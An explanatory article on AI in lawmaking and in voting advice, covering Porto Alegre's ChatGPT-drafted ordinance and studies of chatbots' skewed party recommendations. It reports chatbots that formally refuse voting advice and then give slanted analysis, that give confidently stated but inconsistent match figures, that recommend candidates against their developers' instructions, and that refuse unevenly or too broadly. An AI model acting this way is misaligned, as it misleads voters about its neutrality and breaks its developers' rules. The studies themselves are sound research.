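# AI advice for voters and lawmakers, and which parts of lawmaking should stay human

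## How a law is made and where AI can enter

Lawmaking turns a wish for change into a text that binds everyone under a legislature's authority. In a democracy, voters, legislators and their aides, lawyers, lobbyists and officials all take part. Since about 2023, some of them have given part of the work to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can write and answer in ordinary language. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, lets people use such a model through a chat window. Legislative staff now use chatbots to summarise bills and write new ones, and at least one city has a law that began as a chatbot's answer.

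### The Porto Alegre ordinance

Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, has 1.3 million people and 36 councillors. In June 2023 one of the councillors, Ramiro Rosário, typed a 49-word request into ChatGPT for a municipal law to stop the water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. Constituents had asked him for such a law, according to Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT*. Within seconds the chatbot returned eight articles and a written justification. Several committees vetted the bill, the council passed it unanimously in October, and it took effect on 23 November. Six days later Rosário announced on social media that ChatGPT had written it.

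Prefeitura de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023) is a short law that forbids the water department to charge a customer for replacing a stolen meter unless it proves that the customer neglected to guard against theft. The customer must report the theft at once, and the department then has 30 days to install a new meter. If it misses the deadline, it may not bill for the period without a meter.

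Rosário had deliberately hidden the text's origin from the other 35 councillors. If he had revealed it, he told Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, "the proposal certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". He also wanted to start a debate, and he did. Colleagues felt duped and accused him of lying, according to To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*, and one, João Bosco Vaz, called on the council to revoke the law. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, first spoke of a "dangerous precedent", though he conceded that no rule forbade what Rosário had done. By the next day he had read more and changed his mind, saying that this was going to be a trend, fortunately or unfortunately.

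Earlier that year, Barry Finegold, a state senator in Massachusetts, had run a similar experiment openly, using ChatGPT to help write a bill on AI models. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) reproduces a clause in the bill that announces ChatGPT's help and attributes any errors to the human authors.

The Câmara de Vereadores de Porto Alegre, the city council, voted on an edited version of ChatGPT's text, although press accounts said the text was unchanged. The council's record shows the chatbot's draft beside the version its legislative drafting section sent back. Rosário's office had pasted in the output without changing a word, and nobody there noticed that the justification broke off in mid-sentence. The drafting section did notice. It also turned the free-standing law into a new article in a 1987 act, struck out a clause that let the water department issue further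 rules, and replaced "owner of the property" with "user of the service", which seems to cover a tenant who pays the bill.

Most of the policy survived this revision, including parts that no human had proposed. The model added a deadline, relief from the water bill and an exception for negligence, none of which were in Rosário's prompt. He said he liked the relief from the bill and kept it, even though the idea was not his.

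### How a language model produces text

Rosário thought such clauses came from existing laws. Councillors commonly copy the wording of a similar law from another city, he said in an interview quoted in Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), and ChatGPT does the same from a database of laws. But the version he used, GPT-3.5, had no such database. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in some text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word). The program picks a likely candidate, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. In training, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers to improve the predictions, then train it further to follow instructions. ChatGPT may have written the clause simply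 because thirty days is a common deadline in statutes.

The same procedure can produce a false sentence as easily as a true one. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as a citation of a law that does not exist. In late 2023, the company Vectara found that when summarizing documents, the best GPT model introduced false information about 3% of the time and one of Google's models about 27% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that wrong statutory references remain a known fault of AI-drafted bills.

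Retrieval makes hallucination less likely by letting a model search documents or the web and base its answer on what it finds. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a design in which a model writes a position statement on a bill on behalf of a lawmaker. The software first turns descriptions of the bill's points into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when their meanings are similar. It measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each point in the bill, it looks up stored points on the same broad theme and takes the three nearest that drew a Yes vote, the three nearest that drew a No and the three nearest that drew an abstention. The model writes the statement from these. It can still misread them, but a reader can check the statement against them, whereas nobody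 had a source to check for Rosário's 30 days.

### From election to regulation

AI can enter at every stage of lawmaking. In outline, the stages are these: voters elect representatives, someone researches a problem, someone drafts a bill, the public comments on it, legislators debate and amend it, they vote, and officials fill in the details. The stages overlap and repeat, and procedures differ from country to country.

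Voters can already get help deciding how to vote from a voting advice application, a website where they respond to policy statements and see which parties' positions most closely match their answers, in ranked order. They can also ask a chatbot.

Research establishes how large a problem is, what the law now provides and what other places have tried. The US Congress has its own research agency, the Congressional Research Service. According to FedScoop, the agency plans to test five AI products in the 2027 fiscal year, including ChatGPT and Claude. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) divides policy work into collecting material, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting, and finds a use for language models in all four. It rates them as perhaps most capable at drafting.

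A draft must fit into existing law, which is why Porto Alegre's drafting section went back to an act of 1987. Consultation can come before or after the draft. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) suggests a platform where citizens help identify the key issues of a bill. It also suggests a tool they could use to help set the agenda of a citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary citizens that hears experts, debates and makes recommendations.

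Members then deliberate, exchanging reasons and possibly changing their minds before they decide, and they amend the text, sometimes heavily. The US defence authorisation bill for 2025 left committee at 1,008 pages. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments, the House agreed to 338, and the version it passed ran to 1,484 pages (Burke, 2025, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). Nobody reads all of that closely, so summaries matter. Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House of Representatives, uses language models to condense long bills to a few sentences for colleagues whose support she is seeking (McQue, *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*).

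Legislators have kept the voting stage to themselves. Even software that writes position statements for lawmakers bases them on the vote the lawmaker cast. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* calls it "highly unrealistic" to assume that lawmakers would let an agent vote autonomously on national decisions.

After the vote, officials write the detailed rules that a law authorises. In the United States, agencies must consider public comments on these rules, which gives the public a second round of consultation. Governments have begun to use AI at this stage, perhaps because it attracts less attention. McQue reports that the Trump administration plans to draft federal transport regulations with Google's Gemini. In Virginia, Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered state agencies to scan existing rules with software from Vulcan Technologies, aiming to cut regulation by a third.

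### Who writes bills now

Legislators seldom write their own bills, so a fair test compares AI with the people who do. In Rosário's office, a team of six would normally have spent several days on the water-meter bill. An assistant would have had to learn how the water department works (Rosário had asked the department for help and got no reply), and someone else would have checked the bill against a constitution of more than 64,000 words. Rosário says much of this work is copying.

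Many more people work on bills in the US Congress. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation, which senior staff and eventually the members vet. The non-partisan lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel turn members' policy ideas into legally exact text. The House had 73 of these lawyers in April 2025, 56% of them with less than ten years of service. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, the office prepared 21,484 amendments and 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many bills as members introduced. Even here, legal review is optional. Burke, who heads the office, describes a new "formatting only" track for clients who want their own text laid out as a bill without a lawyer examining it.

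Governments also write bills, using their own lawyers. In May 2025 the legislative drafting unit in the Porto Alegre mayor's secretariat sent the council a bill for a new street-cleaning and waste code, Prefeitura de Porto Alegre's *Projeto de Lei Complementar nº 011/25* (2025). A year earlier the finance department had drafted a bill on a tax-recovery programme, and Procuradoria-Geral do Município de Porto Alegre's *Informação RAJ-PGM nº 2129/2024* (2024) records that the draft went to the city's attorneys for review. A councillor with six aides has nothing comparable, and Vermont legislators, who have no offices or paid staff, have even less.

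Lobbyists and campaign groups supply much of what is missing, including proposals, amendments and sometimes finished text. Priestley based one of her bills on Californian legislation after a language model had pointed her to it and she had contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Outside groups now write with chatbots too, and counsel in the US House can spend longer fixing such drafts than they would spend writing new ones. A chatbot may therefore replace an overworked lawyer, an intern, a law copied from the next city or a lobbyist's draft, and the case for using it depends a good deal on which of these it replaces.

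### Five levels of handing over work

How much of the work the machine does also matters. At the lowest level, it provides information and leaves the conclusions to the reader. For example, the US House has a program called the Comparative Print Suite that shows how a bill would change the text of federal law. If the program cannot confidently place a change, it returns an error, whereas a chatbot might guess.

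A machine that advises goes further and makes proposals. Priestley uploads draft provisions to a language model, asks it for revisions, and then discusses them with another person. At the next level, the machine writes the draft and people start from its text. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative members of the US House, presented a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts that it had prepared with a tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot". The Senate can pass certain budget bills by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but its Byrd Rule requires every provision in them to affect the budget. The tool sifts documents and generates legislative text to fit that rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026).

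A machine recommends a decision when it advises a legislator to support a bill, oppose it, or trade it for something else. The evidence on this use comes more from research than from known practice. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) treats commercial models as possible advisers that analyse legislation and make strategic recommendations, and compares their reasoning on real Romanian bills with the official statements of reasons.

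At the top level, AI makes the decision, which has so far happened only in experiments. *NomicLaw* (2025) simulates lawmaking with ten language models, which propose rules for short legal scenarios, justify them, vote, and earn points based on the outcome. Groups made up of five copies of the same model debated little and often backed their own proposals. People have put forward AI systems as candidates and ministers, but no legislature has given one a binding vote.

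The first four levels are all forms of decision support, in which a person receives information, analysis or advice and then makes the decision. Lawyers also draw the main line between supporting a decision and making it. In *Constitutional Opportunities and Risks of AI in the law-making process*, Bresciani and Palmirani (2024) separate "assistive" AI, which supports human decision-makers, from "decision-making" AI, which a legal norm authorises to take binding decisions without human intervention. They treat "enhancing" AI, which assists by doing what no human could, as a special case of assistive AI. Their test is how much human involvement the law requires, regardless of what happens in practice.

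The obvious objection is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. If members approve whatever the machine produces, it is in effect deciding, even if its role is formally one of support. Bresciani and Palmirani reply that a program which finds typing errors decides nothing, that education can correct the bias, and that a member who chooses to follow a machine blindly has made a political choice, provided the law leaves the member free to choose otherwise. The last reply fits Rosário well enough but fits his 35 colleagues less well, since they were free to reject the bill but did not know a machine had been used. By the formal test, AI was used only to draft the water-meter law, yet the 30-day rule came from a chatbot and took effect without anyone having thought of it first.

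### Three sources of legitimacy

Doing a task well does not give a machine or a person the authority to do it. A consultant who knows more about water meters than the whole council still may not vote on the council. That authority is a matter of legitimacy, the quality that entitles a law to obedience, even from people who opposed it. Political scientists distinguish three sources of legitimacy.

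A law has input legitimacy to the extent that the people who must live under it, or representatives they chose, had a say in making it. In Porto Alegre, elected councillors backed the ordinance, and residents had asked for it.

Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the procedure was open, whether members had the information they needed and a real chance to object, and whether anyone can find out afterwards who did what. Committees examined the water-meter bill, and every member could vote against it. But the councillors who felt duped were complaining about a flaw in the procedure.

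A law gains output legitimacy by solving the problem it addresses at a reasonable cost and without injustice. Rosário defended his silence on this ground, saying it would have been unfair to the people of the city to risk losing the measure simply because an AI had written it.

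## How questionnaires and chatbots match voters to parties

StemWijzer, the Dutch voting advice application that became a model for others, began as a paper quiz in 1989 and moved online in 1998. The Netherlands now has a second one, Kieskompas, and Germany has the Wahl-O-Mat. Instead of clicking through thirty statements, a voter can also type a few opinions into a chatbot and ask which party to choose. Questionnaires and chatbots look much alike to the user, who enters opinions and gets back a party, but they reach the answer in very different ways.

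### Statements, positions and weights

The makers of a voting advice application begin by choosing statements, mostly from the parties' programmes. A useful statement is one the parties disagree on. If every party wants more housing, asking voters whether they want it too doesn't help match them to a party. StemWijzer and Kieskompas ask voters 30 questions and the Wahl-O-Mat asks 38, according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*. Because the makers choose the list in advance, they also decide which issues can affect the result. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, regard this as an enduring weakness of such tools.

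The makers then need every party's position on every statement. StemWijzer asks the parties for their answers and checks these against their programmes, which guards against parties trying to look more moderate than they are. Kieskompas researchers place the parties based on what the parties have published. Political scientists often rely instead on the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists on each country score its parties on numbered scales. The methods can give different results, especially for a party that has kept its position vague.

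The simplest score is the share of statements on which voter and party agree. Suppose there are five statements, and the voter agrees with Party X on the first three and Party Y on the last two. X leads by 60% to 40%. Most tools also let voters mark the issues they care about most, which typically count double. If this voter marks the last two, the total weight is 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7, and Y leads by 4/7 (57%) to 3/7 (43%), although no opinions have changed. The makers' choice of statements also affects the result. If they had left out the third statement and the voter had marked no issues, X and Y would have tied.

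Agreement can also come in degrees. The Wahl-O-Mat awards two points when voter and party give the same answer, one when either of them is neutral and the other is not, and none when they take opposite sides. Atkinson and Saproza use a finer scale, on which voters and parties have positions from 1 to 11 and voters rate each issue's importance from 1 to 5. They call the resulting score congruence:

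congruence = −Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − zᵢ|

Here x is the voter's position on issue i, z is the party's position, and w is the importance the voter gives the issue. A party that agrees with the voter on everything scores zero, and the others score below zero. A gap of three points lowers a party's score by 15 on an issue of the highest importance and by 3 on an issue of the lowest.

Even a transparent tool therefore contains design choices, and some of them determine which party ranks first. The defence of these tools is that anyone can look up the choices and dispute them. According to *AP warns* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, StemWijzer and Kieskompas show where the parties stand and which of them best fit the user's preferences, but do not give voting advice.

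### What a chatbot does with the same opinions

A chatbot has no table of party positions and no scoring rule unless somebody supplies them. It generates its description of a party from patterns in its training text or, if it can search, from the pages the search returns. The reply usually mentions the voter's preferences and priorities, so it reads as though the chatbot had compared them with the parties' positions. The voter cannot check whether it did, or what weights it used.

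The most direct evidence comes from *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) on the 2026 Hungarian election. Its researchers gave ChatGPT a list of opinions that exactly matched those of Fidesz, the governing party, and asked what percentage of them each party shared. For the socialist party MSZP, the same prompt produced a match of 25–35% in one run and 60–70% in another. A working questionnaire would give the same result each time for the same answers. ChatGPT presented both ranges confidently, usually after a disclaimer that no exact calculation was possible.

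Chatbots can get the parties' positions wrong. Atkinson and Saproza cite earlier research in which commercial models struggled to place the German parties where they had placed themselves in the Wahl-O-Mat. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024), on that year's European Parliament elections, found that ChatGPT assigned national parties to the correct parliamentary group 84% of the time.

AI companies have discouraged the use of chatbots for voting advice but have not fully prevented it. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI announced that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users asked. The models that Atkinson and Saproza tried usually still gave a recommendation when pressed. In Hungary, chatbots often formally refused, then gave a long analysis that favoured particular parties. This may be worse than a plain recommendation, because the refusal makes the analysis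 look neutral.

### A few parties take most of the recommendations

The Dutch data protection authority published its warning in October 2025, about a week before a general election. It had compared StemWijzer and Kieskompas with the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral. Its testers gave the chatbots ready-made voter profiles. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that there were 200 for each party in parliament, though press reports differ on the number. In over 56% of cases, the chatbots' top match was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot, the figure was above 80%.

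Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that chatbots put the PVV first 30% of the time and GroenLinks-PvdA first 25% of the time. Fifteen parties sat in the Dutch parliament, so if each had the same number of profiles, a tool that matched every profile to its own party would have put one of those two first about 13% of the time. Four parties, including the Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

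Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on each side had "sucked up all the votes" in its corner. He thought this unsurprising in a program that predicts text, because a party on the voter's side of the spectrum looks like a safe choice. Forecasts also had these two parties winning the most seats. A party's size helps predict how a stranger will vote, but it is a poor guide to whether the stranger agrees with that party. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the chatbots also surprisingly often recommended JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with much less press coverage.

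Guessing by size should do the most damage in local politics, because many Dutch councils have strong local parties that exist nowhere else. The authority tested for this before the municipal elections of March 2026. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the encryption company Beeble, says the test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's model, and that fewer than 1% of their recommendations mentioned a specific local party. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for a precise figure, but NL Times also reported that the authority had found chatbots ignoring local parties.

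Chatbots tested on Danish politics also favoured a few parties, though different ones from those in the Dutch results. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and two colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. They created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper's candidate test, then asked the models to recommend a party. According to a summary in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, three parties came up far too often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the centrist Moderates, and Liberal Alliance on the free-market right. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The summary gives no percentages, so the imbalance is hard to compare with the Dutch one.

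In Hungary the chatbots rarely identified one of the two main contenders as a match. Liberties tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 23 and 24 March 2026, using belief profiles supplied by Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application. The test had 200 runs, covering five profiles, two chatbots, two wordings of the question and ten repetitions of each combination. When a profile matched Fidesz and the question was whom to vote for, Gemini identified Fidesz every time and ChatGPT half the time. When the profile matched Tisza, the leading opposition party, Gemini identified Tisza in 10% of runs and ChatGPT in none. In half of its answers, ChatGPT instead gave the closest match as the Democratic Coalition, a small party polling below the 5% needed to enter parliament.

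Each of those percentages comes from ten runs, so Gemini's 10% was a single answer. The difference between ten out of ten and one out of ten is still large. Outdated information seems a better explanation than political sympathy. Tisza became a serious force only in 2024, and every answer to the Tisza profile discussed parties that were not standing in the election. Gemini gave a match percentage in every run to Momentum, which had dropped out of the race.

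### A German test with real voters

Invented profiles can be unrealistic because few people agree with one party about everything. Atkinson and Saproza instead used 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election and answered a survey afterwards. The survey recorded their positions on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them. Atkinson and Saproza gave these answers to Gemini 3 Flash, twenty people at a time, and had it name a party for each person. They left out age, class, education and party loyalty. For comparison, they calculated each voter's best-matching party with the congruence formula, using party positions from the Chapel Hill survey.

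Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters. Its choice was closer to voters' opinions than the party they had voted for in just over half of cases, the same party in about a third, and further away in about 12%. The average gain amounted to about a point and a half on the 11-point scale, on an issue of the highest importance. People with the least interest in politics stood to gain 43% more than those with the most. Questionnaires seldom reach these people, since the typical user of a voting advice application is young, well educated and already interested in politics.

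These are the best results for a chatbot in any of the tests, but they have a large error towards the right. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, while the formula recommended it to 19–20% and 15% said they had voted for it. Gemini recommended the far-left Die Linke to 2%, compared with the formula's 5%. Most of the mistakes were between parties on the same side of politics. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the formula had matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP, and most voters who should have got Die Linke got the Social Democrats.

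Atkinson and Saproza cannot say why, but they list some possibilities. The AfD may simply appear more often in the training text. Gemini may place the Christian Democrats nearer the centre on immigration than the experts do, which would push voters who want less immigration towards the AfD. It may also follow a different rule. The formula favours the closest party, but some theories of voting hold that people prefer a party that is clearly on their side. Suppose a voter is at 7 on the immigration scale, slightly to the restrictive side of the midpoint at 6, and the parties are at 5 and 11. The formula picks the party at 5, which is two points away rather than four. A rule based on direction picks the party at 11, because it is on the voter's side of the midpoint. Both rules are defensible, but a questionnaire's makers have to choose one and publish it, while a chatbot may switch between them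 without anybody noticing.

The set-up also made the task easier for Gemini than it would be in real use. Voters do not give their opinions as numbers with importance ratings, and a chatbot may draw on earlier conversations with them.

### Japan and the open newspaper

The largest of these experiments took place in Japan, where the prime minister had called a snap election for 8 February 2026 and voters had only days to read the manifestos. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 synthetic voter profiles to five models during the last week of the campaign. The models were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which could search the social network X as well as the web. Each profile gave a gender, a region, and a town or country address. Most also included one left-wing or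 right-wing opinion on one of twelve issues. The model had to choose among eleven parties.

The voter's gender and location hardly affected the models' recommendations, but some policy opinions had large effects. If the voter opposed amending Japan's pacifist constitution, the chance that a model would recommend the Japanese Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Other left-wing opinions on security, nuclear power and corporate donations had similar effects. Opinions on the consumption tax did not, perhaps because nearly every party was promising some kind of cut.

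The parties' positions didn't require this, because on every issue where the Communists took a left-wing line, at least one other party took the same one, most often the small Social Democratic Party. On China, other parties were a better match than the Communists for voters who wanted closer ties. The Communists had told the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* that they neither agreed nor disagreed with strengthening relations, while the Social Democrats and the centre-right party Innovation agreed. Yet GPT-5 Mini was 60 points more likely to recommend the Communists when a voter wanted closer ties, and Gemini was 42 points more likely.

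Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to which websites the models could access. Many large Japanese news organisations try to keep AI companies out, mainly over copyright, by using a robots.txt file, which tells automated programs which pages not to visit. The Communist Party keeps its whole website open, including its daily newspaper, *Akahata*, which has a masthead, signed editorials and ordinary news stories. The party's site was among the most cited sources for several of the models. When Miyazaki and Hall asked models to sort web pages into journalism and public relations, the models reliably classified the big newspapers and broadcasters as journalism but sometimes labelled party pages as news too. That label is not clearly a mistake for *Akahata*, since it is a newspaper, though one owned by a party.

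If this explanation is right, a publisher that blocks AI to protect its journalism may give influence to partisans who leave their pages open. The explanation is plausible and probably matters in some countries, but the paper's data support it less well than its summary suggests. Both versions of Grok drew mainly on national newspapers, which they evidently could still reach. Yet Grok also showed some of the strongest pulls towards the Communists. Letting Grok search X as well changed no party's share by more than two points.

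The best check is to turn the search off, which Miyazaki and Hall did in March. The pull weakened a good deal in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the explanation predicts, but stayed the same or grew in GPT-4o Mini and Grok. Miyazaki and Hall also tested four stronger models. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed the pull with search but refused to answer almost every time without it. In the other three, a left-wing opinion raised the Communists' chances with search by 56 points in GPT-5.4, 46 in Grok 4.20 and 43 in Claude Opus 4.6. Without search, the figures were 60, 40 and 42, so the pages a model finds when it searches cannot be the main cause in those three models. The party's open archive may also have been in their training text, which would support part of the explanation, but nobody has shown that.

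### Leaning, sources and method

These tests do not distinguish between three causes of error that need different fixes. A model may have a political leaning from its training. It may have poor sources, whether outdated training text or an unbalanced set of web pages. Or it may have no defined method for matching a voter's opinions to a party, in which case good information and political neutrality would not be enough.

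Chatbots show signs of political leaning, as most people suspect, but this explains their recommendations badly. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* found that in 2024 ChatGPT rated left and centrist parties in the European Parliament well above conservative and nationalist ones. When the models in the Danish study filled in a candidate test themselves, they came out at the centre or to the left of it. Yet the same models kept recommending Liberal Alliance. Chatbots also recommended Wilders to Dutch voters and recommended the AfD too often to German voters. In Japan, when a profile contained no opinion, three of the five models most often named the Liberal Democrats, the conservative party that has governed for most of the country's post-war history.

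Profiles without opinions are a good way to detect a chatbot's political leaning. Developers can correct it by changing the training and then testing again, country by country, because a correction tuned to American politics may have no effect in Denmark. Miyazaki and Hall found that adding X moved Grok's advice slightly to the left in Japan, although an American might expect a move to the right.

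*Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, in which Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC) summarises the Japanese study, suggests two ways to give chatbots better sources: election commissions could publish every party's positions in machine-readable form, and news organisations could negotiate access for AI companies. An easier option is to limit which sources the chatbot may use. For the German election of 2025, Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers built Wahl.Chat, which answers questions about a party from its manifesto and tells the user when the manifesto doesn't cover the subject. It attributes claims to the party rather than presenting them as facts. However, parties still write manifestos to win votes, and they will learn to write them with chatbots in mind.

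Good instructions to a language model do not make up for missing information. Before the Dutch municipal elections, the website keus.nl offered voting guides for individual towns, generated with Claude. Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026) records local reports of AI-made guides that listed parties that did not exist and asked about matters outside a council's powers. The maker of keus.nl took it offline, calling it an interesting experiment with too many flaws. The interior minister told parliament, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026), that such answers remain unreliable even under very strict instructions. That judgement fits a guide to Gouda generated without a reliable record of the town's parties, but it seems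 too sweeping for language models in general.

A chatbot's lack of a fixed matching method is the easiest fault to detect, since a tester only has to ask the same question twice. It is probably also the easiest to repair, because an ordinary program can do the matching without a language model. The chatbot could discuss the issues with the voter, record the answers and weights, and pass them to a program that applies a published formula to a published table of party positions. The voter could then check the calculation, and the same inputs would always give the same ranking. The model might misread what the voter meant, but the voter could correct the recorded answers and weights before the program ran.

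Existing projects are more cautious. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop a chatbot that explains the terms in a Dutch questionnaire, using answers that researchers wrote in advance. Such explanations address a weakness of the older tools. Jianlong Zhu, a doctoral researcher at Saarland University, points out that a user who does not understand ten of the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements will click at random. Zhu thinks voters should ask chatbots for information about parties, not for recommendations.

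The Dutch authority would prefer chatbots to refuse all requests for voting advice, as they do requests for help building a weapon. Consistent refusal would remove all three kinds of error, but refusals so far have been uneven. GPT-5 Mini refused 16% of the Japanese profiles with a left-wing opinion and 21% of those with a right-wing one. The rate was nearly 38% for profiles of people who wanted fewer foreign workers. Refusals can also be too broad. In 2024 Gemini responded to questions about the European elections by suggesting Google Search, which was little help to people who wanted to know what a party stands for.

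Newer models may not have some of these faults. The newest models named in any of the tests are the four that Miyazaki and Hall added in March 2026. Atkinson and Saproza published in November but used a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and none of the tests covers the flagship models of late 2026. Better models with live search should make fewer mistakes about who is standing, so the Hungarian result may already be out of date. The pull towards Japan's Communists seems more likely to persist, since it appeared in GPT-4o Mini, from 2024, and again in GPT-5.4 almost two years later.

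### What would count as correct advice

Most of these tests treat the result of a questionnaire, or something very like one, as the right answer. This gives the tester something to count, but StemWijzer and Kieskompas can give the same person different results. In Germany the formula matched 19–20% of voters with the AfD, while 15% said they had voted for it. Many of those who were matched with the party but did not report voting for it probably knew they agreed with it and had other reasons not to vote for it. Some may not have noticed how much they agreed with it, or may not have admitted voting for it. Three issues leave out most of what an election is about, including whether a party governed badly last time, which had hurt the FDP.

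How much a test result counts against a chatbot therefore depends on the kind of mistake it found. When a profile copies a party's positions exactly and the chatbot names another party, as happened with the Dutch Christian Democrats and Tisza, the chatbot has failed by nearly any standard. When Gemini and a formula disagree about a real voter who is almost as close to the Christian Democrats as to the AfD, it is less clear that either is wrong, although a disagreement that nearly always favours the same party still needs explaining. In Miyazaki and Hall's profiles, a single opinion about the constitution fits several parties equally well, so recommending the Communists is not wrong in itself. The fault is that the model names them almost every time and doesn't tell the voter that the others were just as close, which a ranked list would have shown.

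Voters may also want advice on tactical voting, local candidates and a party's chances of winning seats, which a measure of agreement doesn't provide. Liberties fairly criticises both chatbots for offering little or nothing on these subjects and treating the vote as a matter of shared values. A voter who followed ChatGPT's recommendation of the Democratic Coalition might not have helped elect anyone. A questionnaire that only counts agreement has the same gap, and would recommend the Democratic Coalition to a voter who agreed with it, whatever its chances.

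## How AI advice affects voters, and the rules that limit it

A bad recommendation matters only if voters ask for it and act on it. Researchers know more about how chatbot conversations affect people than about how many voters have them. Brazil has banned chatbots from recommending candidates, and its experience gives some idea of how well a ban works.

### How many voters ask

One in ten Dutch citizens planned to use a chatbot for voting advice before the parliamentary election of October 2025, according to *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026). In the United Kingdom, before the local elections of May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote, and one in seven were open to doing so.

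More voters report using chatbots for information than for advice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes a survey of 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters, had looked for information directly relevant to their choice. The lower figure for 2026 doesn't mean that use has fallen, because it covers only advice, and asking which party to choose is a much bigger step than looking up a party's housing policy.

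*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from the newsletter caucusai, reported a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters in the United States. Fifteen per cent thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 58% said it was very unlikely. The share who thought it likely was 21% among voters under 35 and 8% among those over 65, and it was 21% among voters of colour and 12% among white voters. Sixty-two per cent expected to use Google Search, which sometimes puts an AI-written summary above its results, so many voters may get an AI answer without asking for one. For comparison, 4% of American voters looked for political information online in 1996, and 29% did in 2004.

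Most of these figures are people's predictions of their own behaviour. Nobody seems to have published a count of actual use in the US midterms of 3 November 2026. But the day before the vote, McQue (2026) wrote in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information.

Long ballots explain much of the American demand. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* describes a Californian, Robert Siebelink, who faced 61 candidates for governor and filled in his whole ballot in under half an hour with Claude's help. Rikki Powers, in Baltimore, spent about 20 hours researching his previous ballot and one hour on this one, including checking some of the links. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), voters said they used chatbots for minor contests with little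 news coverage. Chatbots also have less information to draw on for those contests.

### What people learn from a chatbot

The largest gain in knowledge comes from a chatbot that researchers built for the purpose. Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who had no party affiliation. The biggest, with 2,000 people, took place close to the 2024 election. Participants discussed the issues they cared about with a chatbot that retrieved information from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. According to the university's account (Macdonald, 2026), their knowledge of where the parties stood rose by about 13 percentage points on those issues and about 4 points on others.

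Sevi's team found little effect on which party people preferred or how they intended to vote. Sevi suspects that American politics is so polarised that young people were unwilling to commit to a party even after learning what it stood for, and thinks Canadians might react differently. A neutral adviser should also produce roughly this result, because good advice would move some people left and others right. A small average change therefore does not prove that nobody changed their mind. Macdonald gives no figure for how long the knowledge lasted.

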